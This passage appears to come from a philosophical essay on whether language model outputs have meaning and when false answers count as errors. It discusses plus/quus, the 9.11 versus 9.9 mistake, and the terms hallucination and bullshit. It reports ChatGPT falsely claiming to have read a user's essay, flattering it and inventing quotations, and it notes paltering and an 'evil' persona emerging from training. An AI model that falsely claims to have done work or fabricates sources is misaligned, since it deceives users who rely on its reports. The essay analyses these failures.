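The rotated vector with the adjusted weights gives exactly the same result as before. For example, suppose the vectors for "cats" and "dogs" are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the next layer uses only the first number. A quarter turn changes the vectors to (−2, 1) and (−1, 3). If the next layer now uses the second number, it still receives 1 for cats and 3 for dogs. To make the previous layer produce the rotated vectors, we multiply its weights by R. This works wherever the network only multiplies and adds. If it applies a curved function to each number separately, most rotations will change the result.

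The argument proves that a number in a vector has no meaning apart from the weights that produce and use it. Anyone who says the first number in a layer stands for cats has to explain what makes the model treat that number differently from a mixture of several numbers. This is also why two copies of a model trained from different starting points can't be compared number by number.

But the rotation doesn't show that a vector's meaning is indeterminate. It resembles Putnam's swap of Madrid and Paris, except that Putnam kept the words and changed what they stood for. The rotation replaces the vector for cats with one that has the same causes and effects, so the new vector carries the same information and is used in the same way. It is a second way to represent cats, much as the French "chat" is another word for a cat and not another meaning of "cat". The actual model's weights also determine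 which of the two vectors it uses.

### What a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a method that labels internal states by what they dispose a model to output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer they calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

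which measures how a small change to a vector h in that layer would change the final layer's vector, at the same position in the text or a later one. They average over a thousand prompts, so that J reflects a general tendency and not the needs of one context. Multiplying h by J, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a score for every token. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the high-scoring tokens included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output.

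They also swapped one of these contents for another. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a case in which the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage. Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French". Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer about the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

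One swap had several effects that make sense together, which is better evidence of what a state represents than a single changed answer would be. The result also shows that we can't always attribute one belief to the whole model. The model treated the text as French when answering questions, but whatever guided its continuation still registered Spanish. Each state may have definite content even though "The model believes the passage is French" is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

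The method may also help with ambiguity. Dehaene and colleagues report that when a model received ambiguous evidence, its early layers represented the ambiguity, but the states found by the lens soon switched to one possibility. If ambiguous words work the same way, a model writing a caption about a bat could represent only the animal before it finished the caption.

However, the lens doesn't give a unique description. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a vector can be decomposed into the lens's directions in many ways, as in the red square example. Gurnee and colleagues choose among them by allowing only a small number of directions at once, and they call the exact number somewhat arbitrary. The basic method also finds only concepts that have a single token, and the states it picks out account for less than a tenth of the variation in a layer. Its labels are English words, so when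 we use it we have to assume that we know what those words mean.

### Narrowing the candidates

Allowing only linear mappings is the obvious remedy for Sutter and colleagues' result. Some evidence supports this restriction. As the largest Pythia model learned the task with Juana and Kristi, linear mappings became more successful roughly in step with the model, while flexible mappings were nearly perfect from the beginning. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify the restriction formally, and they cite evidence that models encode some concepts non-linearly. Like Lewis's preference for natural classes, the restriction needs a reason beyond removing unwanted interpretations. Requiring a mapping to work for names it wasn't fitted on is easier to defend, since a model that really uses an algorithm for names should use it for new ones.

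Simplicity helps less in choosing between explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one candidate. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test. For example, it might have to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for ignoring any part it leaves out. They also consider not requiring a unique explanation, since one that lets an engineer predict and control a network may be good enough. That is reasonable in engineering, but it doesn't settle which explanation is true.

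Sun and Toneva try to establish when two interpretations differ at all. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this without knowing the interpretations, they make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task. They measure how well a linear transformation turns one network's vectors into another's. The score is near 1 if two networks resemble each other about as closely as they resemble their own variants.

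To check the measure, they built networks by hand to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their methods sorted the list and two counted the numbers. Networks with the same method scored high. Different sorting methods scored 0.43 with one another on average, while sorting and counting scored 0.01. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 with each other on average, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found the families use different circuits.

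These results show that some differences between algorithms are real and measurable, even when many descriptions fit each network. They don't establish what a network's states are about. If one interpreter labels a state "rabbit" and another labels it "rabbit stage", every network that fits one label also fits the other, so the measure can't distinguish between the two labels.

### Missing evidence or no fact?

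In ordinary underdetermination, some evidence is missing. But Méloux and colleagues knew all the XOR network's weights and could calculate its activity for any input, so it is hard to say what evidence could be missing. One might conclude that Quine's view applies to networks, and that there is no fact about which algorithm this one runs.

That conclusion would follow only if passing their tests were enough to make an explanation correct, and the untrained Pythia models show that passing the swapping test isn't enough. The XOR experiments lacked a good enough standard for judging the facts. The results therefore show that current tests underdetermine the explanation, without establishing that it is indeterminate. Better standards have already eliminated some candidates, such as the mappings that failed on new names, and others turn out to be partial descriptions of the same state. Two algorithms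 might still pass every reasonable test, especially in a network that does as little as the XOR network. It would then be plausible that no fact makes one of them the real one.

Even this would not make the network's output indeterminate. Rival explanations put an output's meaning in doubt only if they differ about what the states represent. On every explanation of the XOR network, it gives the same answer to each input, and its 1s and 0s stand for true and false. The researchers decided in advance what the 1s and 0s stood for, and did not count interpretations that merely swapped the two. Similarly, two accounts of how a language model keeps track of Sita and Maya could differ about the steps but agree that it has placed Maya in Lima.

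Looking inside the model can resolve some disagreements of that kind, as the Othello experiment shows, but not all of them, because what a word refers to may depend on facts outside the model, as "water" does in the Twin Earth case. Chalmers accepts this and suggests adding facts about the model's environment to the evidence. Where those facts aren't available, he would settle for a description that works on either planet, such as "the clear liquid around here".

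## When is a false answer an error rather than a misreading?

If a guest calls your oboe a fine clarinet, he may mean what you mean by "clarinet" and falsely believe the instrument is one, or he may use the word for oboes and believe something true. An interpreter has the same choice with every wrong answer from a language model. She can keep the usual meaning of the words and attribute a mistake, or interpret the words differently so that the answer is true.

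Changing a word's meaning to make one statement true, as the principle of charity seems to favour, usually makes other statements false. Suppose the guest adds that clarinets have a single reed. This is true of clarinets and false of oboes, so an interpreter who takes "clarinet" to mean "oboe" removes one mistake and creates another.

### Plus and quus

In 1982 Kripke drew from Wittgenstein's later work an argument that past use never settles this choice. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he set the argument out as it had struck him, without endorsing it.) Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply it to language models. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests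 that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Everything you have done with "plus" fits both functions. If you meant quus, the answer that agrees with your past meaning is 5. The sceptic asks what fact about you rules out quus, without claiming that you meant it. Saying that you learned to add by counting two heaps together doesn't help, because your past counting also fits a deviant rule that goes wrong for large heaps.

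"Rabbit" and "rabbit stage" apply on all the same occasions, but plus and quus give different answers for 68 and 57, so we can ask a model to add those numbers. If it answers 5, we still have to decide whether it added wrongly or computed quus correctly. If it answers 125, a function like quus that differs from plus only for larger numbers fits just as well as plus.

Some models behave somewhat like this. Barman and colleagues report that models added numbers almost perfectly up to the greatest length in their training data, and that accuracy collapsed beyond it. They conclude that the models had not learned the rule, since someone who knew it would get gradually worse at longer sums through lapses of memory. An interpreter could instead say that each model flawlessly computes a function that matches addition only up to a certain length. Hardly anyone would say this, but we need a reason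 to call the answers to the longer sums wrong instead.

### What would make 5 the wrong answer?

One reply to the sceptic is that you mean addition if you are disposed to give the sum when asked, even for numbers nobody has asked you about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* lists this as one of the two most discussed attempts to say what fact makes it true that you mean addition. The other, non-reductionism, holds that meaning addition is a fact we can't explain in other terms, so it gives an interpreter of models little to look for.

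The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes two standard problems for the dispositional view. First, our dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. Second, people make systematic errors. A pupil who always forgets to carry is disposed to answer 85 when asked for 36 plus 59. If her dispositions fix what she means by "plus", she means a function whose value for 36 and 59 is 85, and her answer is right. The dispositional view therefore implies that nobody can make the same mistake consistently.

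This second problem is especially serious for a language model. Given its weights and a fixed sampling rule, engineers can find out what it would output for any prompt it can process. If these dispositions alone determined meaning, every stable answer would be correct. A defender of the dispositional view can count only dispositions under good conditions, which for the pupil might mean being rested and checking her work, and for a model might include room to write out its reasoning. But if we select those conditions because they produce sums, we have already assumed that the pupil or the model means addition. Kripke raised the same difficulty about machines, since whether a machine is malfunctioning seems to depend on what somebody meant it to do.

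Theories of function try to supply a standard without that assumption. A heart that stops pumping still has the function of pumping, and a habit of using "plus" could likewise have the function of giving sums even when it fails to. *Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, combines ideas from Millikan, Fred Dretske and others into a functional account of dispositions that is meant to solve both problems. As with the vector for Birmingham, selection may fail to separate two functions, since a model trained only on numbers below 57 would be rewarded equally for plus and for quus. But the English word "plus" has a longer history, and people have kept using it partly because it gives the right totals for large bills. Whether the answer 5 is a malfunction therefore depends on whether we are asking about the word or about the state inside the model.

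On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, nothing about a person considered alone makes 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57. We say that she means addition because her answers usually agree with ours and she accepts correction when they don't. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) infers that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Barman and colleagues also contrast a speaker, whom others in an ongoing practice hold to the rule, with a model under test, whose answers are compared only with a fixed record of past judgements.

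The contrast is less sharp for a chatbot in use, since people correct it in conversation and developers train later versions on ratings. But even if a chatbot follows no rules at all, the community's standard still determines the correct answer to "What is 68 plus 57?", because the question is in the community's language. A pocket calculator that displays 5 has given a wrong answer, whether or not it follows rules. The community's standard is therefore enough to call an output false, but to say that the model made a mistake, as the pupil did, we also need some fact about the model.

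### Is 9.11 greater than 9.9?

In 2024 several chatbots drew attention for answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The answer is false if the numbers are decimals, since 9.9 equals 9.90, but true if they are software versions, since version 9.11 comes two releases after version 9.9. Either the models made a mistake about decimals, or readers misread a correct statement about versions.

The prompt usually makes clear what the question was about. Someone who asks which number is bigger wants to compare decimals, while someone who asks which release is newer wants to compare version numbers. When a model gets the first question wrong, it is harder to tell whether it compared the decimals badly or read them as something else, such as version numbers.

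A model's written reasoning provides some evidence of whether a false answer is an error or a misreading. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reproduces the reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, about 9.11 and 9.8. The text first describes the task as a comparison of decimal numbers. It then gives the whole-number parts as equal and .11 as greater than .8, on the grounds that 11 is greater than 8. An interpreter who takes this to be about version numbers also has to find new meanings for "decimal" and ".11". Such text can misdescribe what happened inside a model, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 did, but the interpreter still has to make sense of it as part of the output.

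*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the answer to tokenisation. The tokeniser often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", and the model then compares the last tokens. This would rank 9.11 above 9.9, as version numbering does, even if the model did not treat them as version numbers.

A model that consistently used either method should get other pairs wrong as well. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tried five pairs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, asking which number was bigger. With the prompt laid out as a question after "Q:" and a space for the answer after "A:", the results were as follows:

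| Pair | Larger decimal | Later version | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.7 | 8.12 | right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.85 | right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.4 | 3.25 | right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.9 | 10.11 | wrong |

If Llama had been reading the numbers as versions, it would have got all five pairs wrong, but it got only two wrong. In a plainer format that ended with "Answer:", it also got 9.8 and 9.11 right. To count every answer as correct, an interpreter would have to say that "bigger" means "later version" for some pairs in one format and "greater in value" otherwise, which is as artificial as quus. Five pairs are not many, and although Sandoval ran the main question a thousand times in each format, he always took the most probable token, so the repetitions add little evidence. Still, "Llama compares decimals and sometimes gets them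 wrong" describes these answers much better.

Changing the model's internal states gives further evidence about the cause. In October 2024 the research organisation Transluce used a tool called Monitor to examine Llama-3.1-8B as it made this mistake. It found active neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, and switching off such neurons could correct the answer. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Sandoval later corrected the same answer by copying attention patterns in the tenth layer from the plain format into the question-and-answer format, and produced the mistake by copying them the other way. The repair did not work for 10.9 and 10.11.

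Transluce's intervention fits two descriptions of Llama's false answer equally well. Llama may have been comparing decimals while an association with verses interfered, or it may have been ordering verses and switched to comparing decimals when Transluce suppressed the neurons. The intervention identifies something that contributed to the answer, but we need other evidence to decide whether it interfered with the comparison or led Llama to answer a different question. The wording of the prompt and the pairs that Llama got right both favour interference.

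Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a similar gap between what models encode and what they answer. They asked seven small open models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models answered correctly only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, but a simple classifier could identify the larger number from their internal states with over 90 per cent accuracy. We would expect this result if the models had the information but failed to use it. However, Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers show what the models represent without showing whether the models use it.

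Two of the seven, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always answered with the second number, whatever the values. If "larger" meant "mentioned second", they would nearly always have been right. But Yuchi and colleagues also found that models compared numbers in the same notation with perfect accuracy, and many of those answers would be wrong on that reading. The reinterpretation removes some errors but creates others, as with the guest and his clarinet.

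Sometimes a prompt doesn't settle which question a model should answer, so the answer can't simply be right or wrong. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, point out that "911" can be a quantity or a string of digits. They asked six models how similar pairs of whole numbers were. The judgements blended closeness in value with closeness in spelling, which is high for 100 and 200 because they differ by one digit. Since the prompt didn't specify which kind of similarity was meant, neither influence was a mistake. When Marjieh and colleagues specified that the items were integers, the influence of spelling weakened but didn't disappear, and what remained was a mistake. They also asked models to choose the test tube whose concentration was closest to a target. If the target is 331 and the choices are 231 and 357, a model that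 picks 231 because it shares two digits with the target has made an error, since 357 is closer in value.

### What Amanda Guinzburg's complaint assumes

We can see what went wrong in Amanda Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT, which Stone and Stojnić go through in detail, without choosing between two number systems. When she asked how ChatGPT would know which of her essays were strongest, it answered that it would read them, as an editor or agent would. She sent a link, and it called the essay "a stunning piece", though it had not retrieved the text. She then asked whether it was really reading her work, since it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. It replied that it was reading every word, and that her line about Madonna and her description of Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown" had stayed with it, though she had written neither. ChatGPT eventually apologised and said that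 it couldn't open this essay on Substack but could usually read posts on Medium, although according to Stone and Stojnić it had not read the ones on Medium either.

Each criticism of ChatGPT here depends on what its words meant. Its claim to be reading was false only if "reading" had its ordinary meaning, its praise was flattery only if "that" referred to her essay, and the quotations were fabricated only if the output attributed them to her. This is why Stone and Stojnić hold that accusing a model of hallucination presupposes that its output has a meaning.

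Guinzburg asked in ordinary English whether ChatGPT had read her essays, so it would be no use to her to excuse its answer by taking "reading" to mean producing text in response to a link. That meaning would make the claim to have read them true, but it would also make it hard to explain the phrase "every word" and ChatGPT's later admission that it "never saw" the passages on Madonna and Instagram. Stone and Stojnić suggest that a more accurate reply to her first question would have described a statistical summary of her writing, but that is a different sentence and doesn't give the meaning of the one ChatGPT produced.

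### Error without meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that outputs are meaningless because language models lack intentions. If they are right, ChatGPT said nothing false about Guinzburg's essay. They can still describe what went wrong, because they call hallucinations sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". Readers supply this interpretation, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz" meaning, by pretending that somebody wrote the text. The line about Instagram is a false statement about the essay only within that pretence, but ChatGPT still produced a string of characters likely to give Guinzburg a false belief, which is enough to justify a complaint.

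On this view there are no misreadings either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a reader took "bat" to mean the sports equipment in the chatbot's answer about flying mammals, this would not strictly be a misunderstanding, because the chatbot had no intention for the reader to misunderstand. It would just be a bad choice of interpretation, since it makes the sentence obviously false.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend the interpretation that we can expect to give us the most knowledge. Under this rule, "9.11 is greater than 9.9" is still an error when it answers a question about decimals, even though it would be true of software versions. The reader has to choose an interpretation before she knows which sentences are true, and she pretends that the speaker is cooperative and so is answering the question asked. The rule gives the ordinary verdict whenever the prompt makes the topic clear.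 When it doesn't, a programmer could reasonably pretend that the speaker meant versions, and a schoolteacher that the speaker meant decimals, so one would count the sentence true and the other false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to accept that neither would be wrong, whereas people who think the output has a meaning of its own can say that one of them may be.

### Invented names and citations

The journalist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days. Stone and Stojnić quote his report that it found almost a dozen options, "all of them real". Klein first checked whether the names referred to real camps, since only then could he check whether the camps suited him. Invented citations, which have caused trouble in court cases and government reports, fail the first check.

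Suppose a chatbot outputs, "In *Rabbits and Reference*, Quine argued that children count rabbits before they can name them." Quine wrote no such book, but philosophers disagree about whether that makes the sentence false. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "The present King of France is bald" is false because its meaning includes, among other things, the claim that France has a king. By the same reasoning, the chatbot's sentence is false. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the sentence about the king only presupposes that he exists, and that if he doesn't, the question of its truth or falsity doesn't arise. On his view, the chatbot's sentence is probably neither true nor false.

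In practice the sentence is defective either way and will mislead a reader who relies on it. The dispute matters more to someone who has to sort outputs into true and false, but she can often avoid it by choosing a different sentence to judge. "Quine wrote a book called *Rabbits and Reference*" seems plainly false, since a complete list of his books would refute it. Similarly, Guinzburg's essay exists and we can check that it doesn't contain the phrase about Instagram, so the claim that it does is false whatever we say about "that Madonna line".

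An interpreter also has to distinguish invented citations from garbled ones. If a chatbot outputs "Quine, *Word and Object*, 1963", the output refers to Quine's book, because the title traces back to it, but gives a date three years too late. An invented title such as *Rabbits and Reference*, put together from patterns common to many philosophy books, doesn't trace back to any particular book. The interpreter needs evidence that a citation derives from a particular book before she treats it as garbled. Almost any invented citation resembles a real one, so charitably matching each to the nearest real book would turn almost every invention into a slip.

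### Who got it wrong?

An invented name is not an error if the user asked for a story. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a ship's captain in 1750, and it outputs, "I have never seen a steamship." Someone who objects that the chatbot has never seen any ship has misread the sentence. If the captain then says that the Pacific is the smallest ocean, the character may be ignorant, or the model may have made an error about geography while playing a character who would know better.

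In 2023 Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed that we think of chatbots as playing characters, and used this idea to distinguish several ways a chatbot can produce a falsehood. It may make something up, as with the lines attributed to Guinzburg. It may play someone who is wrong in good faith. For example, a model trained on text that ended in 2021 might have output in 2023 that France were football's world champions, although Argentina had won the title in 2022. Or it may play someone who deceives, such as a car dealer who denies that a car has been in an accident when the prompt states that it has. In Shanahan's view, the good faith and the deceit belong to the character, so we don't have to suppose that the underlying model believes or intends anything.

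The helpful assistant might be a character as well. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a newer view on which later training and the developer's instructions shape an assistant persona, and the model by default predicts how that persona would behave. ChatGPT's claim to have read every word might then count as true in the fiction, since a helpful editor would have read them, but Guinzburg had not agreed to any fiction. An actor's medical advice deceives nobody on stage, but it counts as real advice if he gives it to a patient in a hospital.

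Beckmann and Butlin set out several candidates for what we might be interpreting. The model is the abstract function defined by an architecture and its weights. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. A thread continues through a conversation even when the service switches from one model to another. A persona can recur in many conversations. (A particular computer is a poor candidate, because one conversation may move between data centres, and one machine may handle many conversations at once.)

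The choice of what to interpret affects which outputs have to be consistent with each other. Llama gave different answers in different formats when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is greater, so the model as a whole has no single view of the matter, though it might have one within a conversation. David Chalmers rejects the model as the thing to interpret, partly because its behaviour varies so much between contexts, and he prefers threads. Suppose a service starts a conversation with one model, which outputs that 9.11 is greater, and then switches to another, which outputs, "I was wrong." If we are interpreting the thread, a speaker has corrected itself, but if we are interpreting virtual instances, the second has admitted to an error that the first made.

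Beckmann and Butlin defend virtual instances because, within a conversation, attention passes on the results of earlier processing as well as the words. Jonathan Birch had argued that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, and he thinks this is too little for a lasting speaker. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views based on personas. In some experiments, training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code gave it a broadly "evil" persona that appeared in unrelated conversations. If such a model then gives false medical advice, someone who looks at many of its conversations may suspect deceit, where a single conversation would have suggested ignorance.

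For most outputs, the choice of speaker affects whom we blame, not whether the sentence is false. "9.11 is greater than 9.9", in answer to a question about decimals, is false whoever produced it. Sentences with "I" are different, because their truth can depend on what "I" refers to, and Beckmann and Butlin cite Shanahan's suggestion that this may vary with context. In Guinzburg's case, the claim to have read every word of her essay would be true only if "I" referred to an imaginary editor, because the model, the conversation and the thread had not retrieved the essay.

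## What do "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" say about a model?

ChatGPT attributed to Amanda Guinzburg a line about Instagram that she had never written. Most people would call this a hallucination, but some would call it confabulation or bullshit. Each word implies that the output was false, but also suggests a different cause. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there. A person who confabulates fills a gap in memory without meaning to deceive, and a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. The suggested cause can be wrong even when the output is plainly false.

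### Perceiving what is not there

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) traces "hallucination" to pathology and psychology, where it means perceiving something that isn't there. Researchers working on text generation borrowed the word for output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to a source, such as a summary that included something the article didn't. It later became the usual word for any plausible falsehood from a chatbot.

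Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject the "hallucination" metaphor and its two main rivals. They think a metaphor can fail because the familiar thing is too unlike the unfamiliar one, because the two can't be workably matched up, or because the familiar thing is itself unclear. In their view, "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Scientists disagree about what hallucinations are. Hallucinations are conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have such experiences. They also occur in perception, whereas producing a sentence is an action.

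The disagreement among scientists is the weakest of these objections, because people understand even Pantsar and Fabry's own example of an unclear metaphor, "life is hell", without agreeing about what hell is. The objection about perception is stronger, because ChatGPT had not retrieved Guinzburg's essay and so had no essay to misperceive. Hicks, Humphries and Slater make a similar point in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. Macbeth's normally reliable eyesight fails when he sees a dagger in the air, but a chatbot that produces text has no eyesight. The hallucination metaphor fits better when a model describes a photograph and mentions a dog that isn't in it.

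Pantsar and Fabry also worry that readers will take the metaphor literally. They cite research on people's tendency to treat machines as human, but no study comparing readers who saw the word "hallucination" with readers who saw a different word. Many technical terms began as metaphors, and few people take the term "computer bug" literally.

### Filling a gap

In 2023 the journalist Benj Edwards proposed "confabulation" instead of "hallucination". Pantsar and Fabry quote him as saying that ChatGPT confabulates when information is missing from its data and it fills the gaps with plausible words. *Confabulation* (2024) also argues that most so-called hallucinations are closer to confabulations, and that treating them as such gives researchers a more flexible way to measure and analyse inaccurate output.

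Pantsar and Fabry object that "confabulation" has no settled meaning either. If it means false memories of one's own past, chatbots can't confabulate, because they have no personal past. If it means the stories people tell to make sense of themselves, there is no evidence that chatbots do that. (The version they published in *Synthese* in 2026 lists only hallucinating and bullshitting as the most popular metaphors.) But Edwards's use of the word requires only that something plausible fills a gap, and people fill gaps in their knowledge of history or geography as well as in their memories of their own lives.

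Whether there was a gap is a factual question, and the answer varies from case to case. ChatGPT lacked the text of Guinzburg's essay, so there the description fits. It fits less well when a model has stored a fact but can't retrieve it, as Calderon and colleagues often found with GPT-5. It doesn't fit Llama's answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.8 at all, because Llama compared similar pairs correctly and had everything it needed in the prompt. "Confabulation" can therefore explain some errors, but it is a poor name for all of them. (Some researchers now give it a narrower technical sense, which they define by a test.)

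### Hard and soft bullshit

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshitting from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead us away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't, and what he says may even be true. A student who talks confidently in a seminar about a book he hasn't read is bullshitting, because he wants to sound well read and doesn't care whether he describes the book correctly. Frankfurt called this attitude an "indifference to how things really are".

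Frankfurt added that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about what he is doing, in a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. The student, for example, wants us to think he is trying to describe the book. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in a paper also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, don't require this deception for an utterance to be bullshit, only that the speaker be indifferent to whether it is true. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his agenda, and soft bullshit if he doesn't.

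"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because it can't care about truth and its designers made it to produce text that looks like an attempt to state facts. The paper makes a more tentative case that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which requires an intention. It argues that if we attribute intentions to ChatGPT because of how it was designed, we should also say that ChatGPT tries to mislead us about what it is doing.

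Pantsar and Fabry reply that describing a system as if it had an intention doesn't give it one. The developers have intentions, but there is no evidence that they set out to deceive users in this way, and a theory about the developers wouldn't be a theory about ChatGPT. Their reply seems right about hard bullshit. Pantsar and Fabry also object to calling ChatGPT's output soft bullshit, because ChatGPT has no agenda. Hicks and colleagues can accept that it has none, since a system without an agenda can't intend to mislead anyone about its agenda.

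But soft bullshit then becomes too easy to produce. A thermometer can't care about truth either, but we don't call its readings bullshit, because they depend on the temperature. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* objects that Frankfurt's project was moral. When we accuse the student of indifference, we blame him for ignoring a standard he could have respected. If a chatbot can't care about anything, the accusation has to be that its mechanism produces sentences regardless of whether they are true, which is a claim engineers can test.

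Hicks and colleagues conclude in Scientific American that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things", because nothing in the process checks for truth. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) similarly objects that people judge an output to be a "hallucination" afterwards, although the model produced it in the same way as any other. But this argument is no more decisive than Mácha's similar one about models' beliefs, since a thermometer also produces accurate and inaccurate readings in the same way.

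### Does rewarding correct answers make a model less indifferent?

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human feedback makes chatbots structurally indifferent to truth. It says people reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth", so the model learns to seem reliable. This is too strong, because people who recognise a wrong answer can mark it down, and Pantsar and Fabry count factual accuracy among the aims of this training. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, rewarding only correct ones. Wyatt's *Output first* reports a 2025 argument by the philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan that models tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so calling them wholly indifferent is misleading.

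High accuracy alone wouldn't settle this, since true sentences are usually plausible and a model whose output depended only on plausibility would produce many of them. Questions whose most plausible or most welcome answer is false provide better evidence. If training for correctness makes a model more likely to answer such questions truthfully, its output depends on the truth at least to that extent. The improvement might not carry over to other subjects. For example, rewarding a chatbot for correct sums may do nothing to stop it from falsely claiming to have read an essay.

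Some evidence suggests that training on human preferences can make models more indifferent to truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures this indifference with a "Bullshit Index" and finds that such training is associated with more of it, and with more frequent and more harmful paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a dealer might mention that a car passed its last inspection but not that it was later in an accident. Paltering doesn't fit the description "indifferent to truth" very well, because the dealer takes care to say only what is true. Perhaps raters punish falsehoods they notice and reward encouraging answers, so models learn to avoid obvious falsehoods but still mislead.

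Even a reward for correct answers gives a model no reason to admit ignorance. The researchers behind *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), who include Adam Kalai, asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. They argue that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. In a passage that Wyatt quotes, OpenAI summarises their explanation as being that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a one in ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always better than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess that is right with probability p is worth making only when

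p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model should guess only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a penalty of nine points, it should be at least 90 per cent sure.

Training that rewards correct answers therefore weakens the charge of indifference without removing it. The truth then affects which title a model gives, but unless training also penalizes wrong answers, a lack of evidence doesn't affect whether the model gives one. A student who guesses in an exam wants to be right, so he isn't indifferent to the truth in Frankfurt's sense, but he still presents a guess as if he knew the answer.

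### Judging only the output

Gunkel and Coghlan think we should call an output bullshit because of its own flaws, such as falsehood, exaggeration or false profundity, regardless of the process that produced it. Wyatt supports them with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Hicks and colleagues' view implies that both outputs are bullshit, but most people would say this only of the list.

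Wyatt takes an example from the philosopher Florian Cova. A waiter at a pretentious French restaurant tells a tourist that a dish on the menu is "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", when it is sardines in oil. An experienced diner could work out from the name roughly what the dish contains, so Cova concludes that bullshit can be true and can even track the truth. On his account, a claim is bullshit if it seems to make an interesting contribution to an inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked closely would find it much less interesting.

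Wyatt proposes a simpler definition, on which an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. This covers the invented articles but seems to exclude the sardine example, because "Prince of the Seas" at least suggests seafood, which helps a tourist who wants to avoid fish. The definition is also too broad, since a careful doctor who relies on a broken thermometer may tell a patient something useless without bullshitting. Cova's definition fits the sardine example better because it requires only that the contribution be much less interesting than it seemed.

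Someone who calls an output bullshit in Cova's or Wyatt's sense says nothing about why the model produced it. This avoids attributing attitudes to a chatbot, but the word now stands for two different complaints, one about how a model works and one about its output. Claude's review is bullshit only in the first sense.

### Conflict with a source or with the facts

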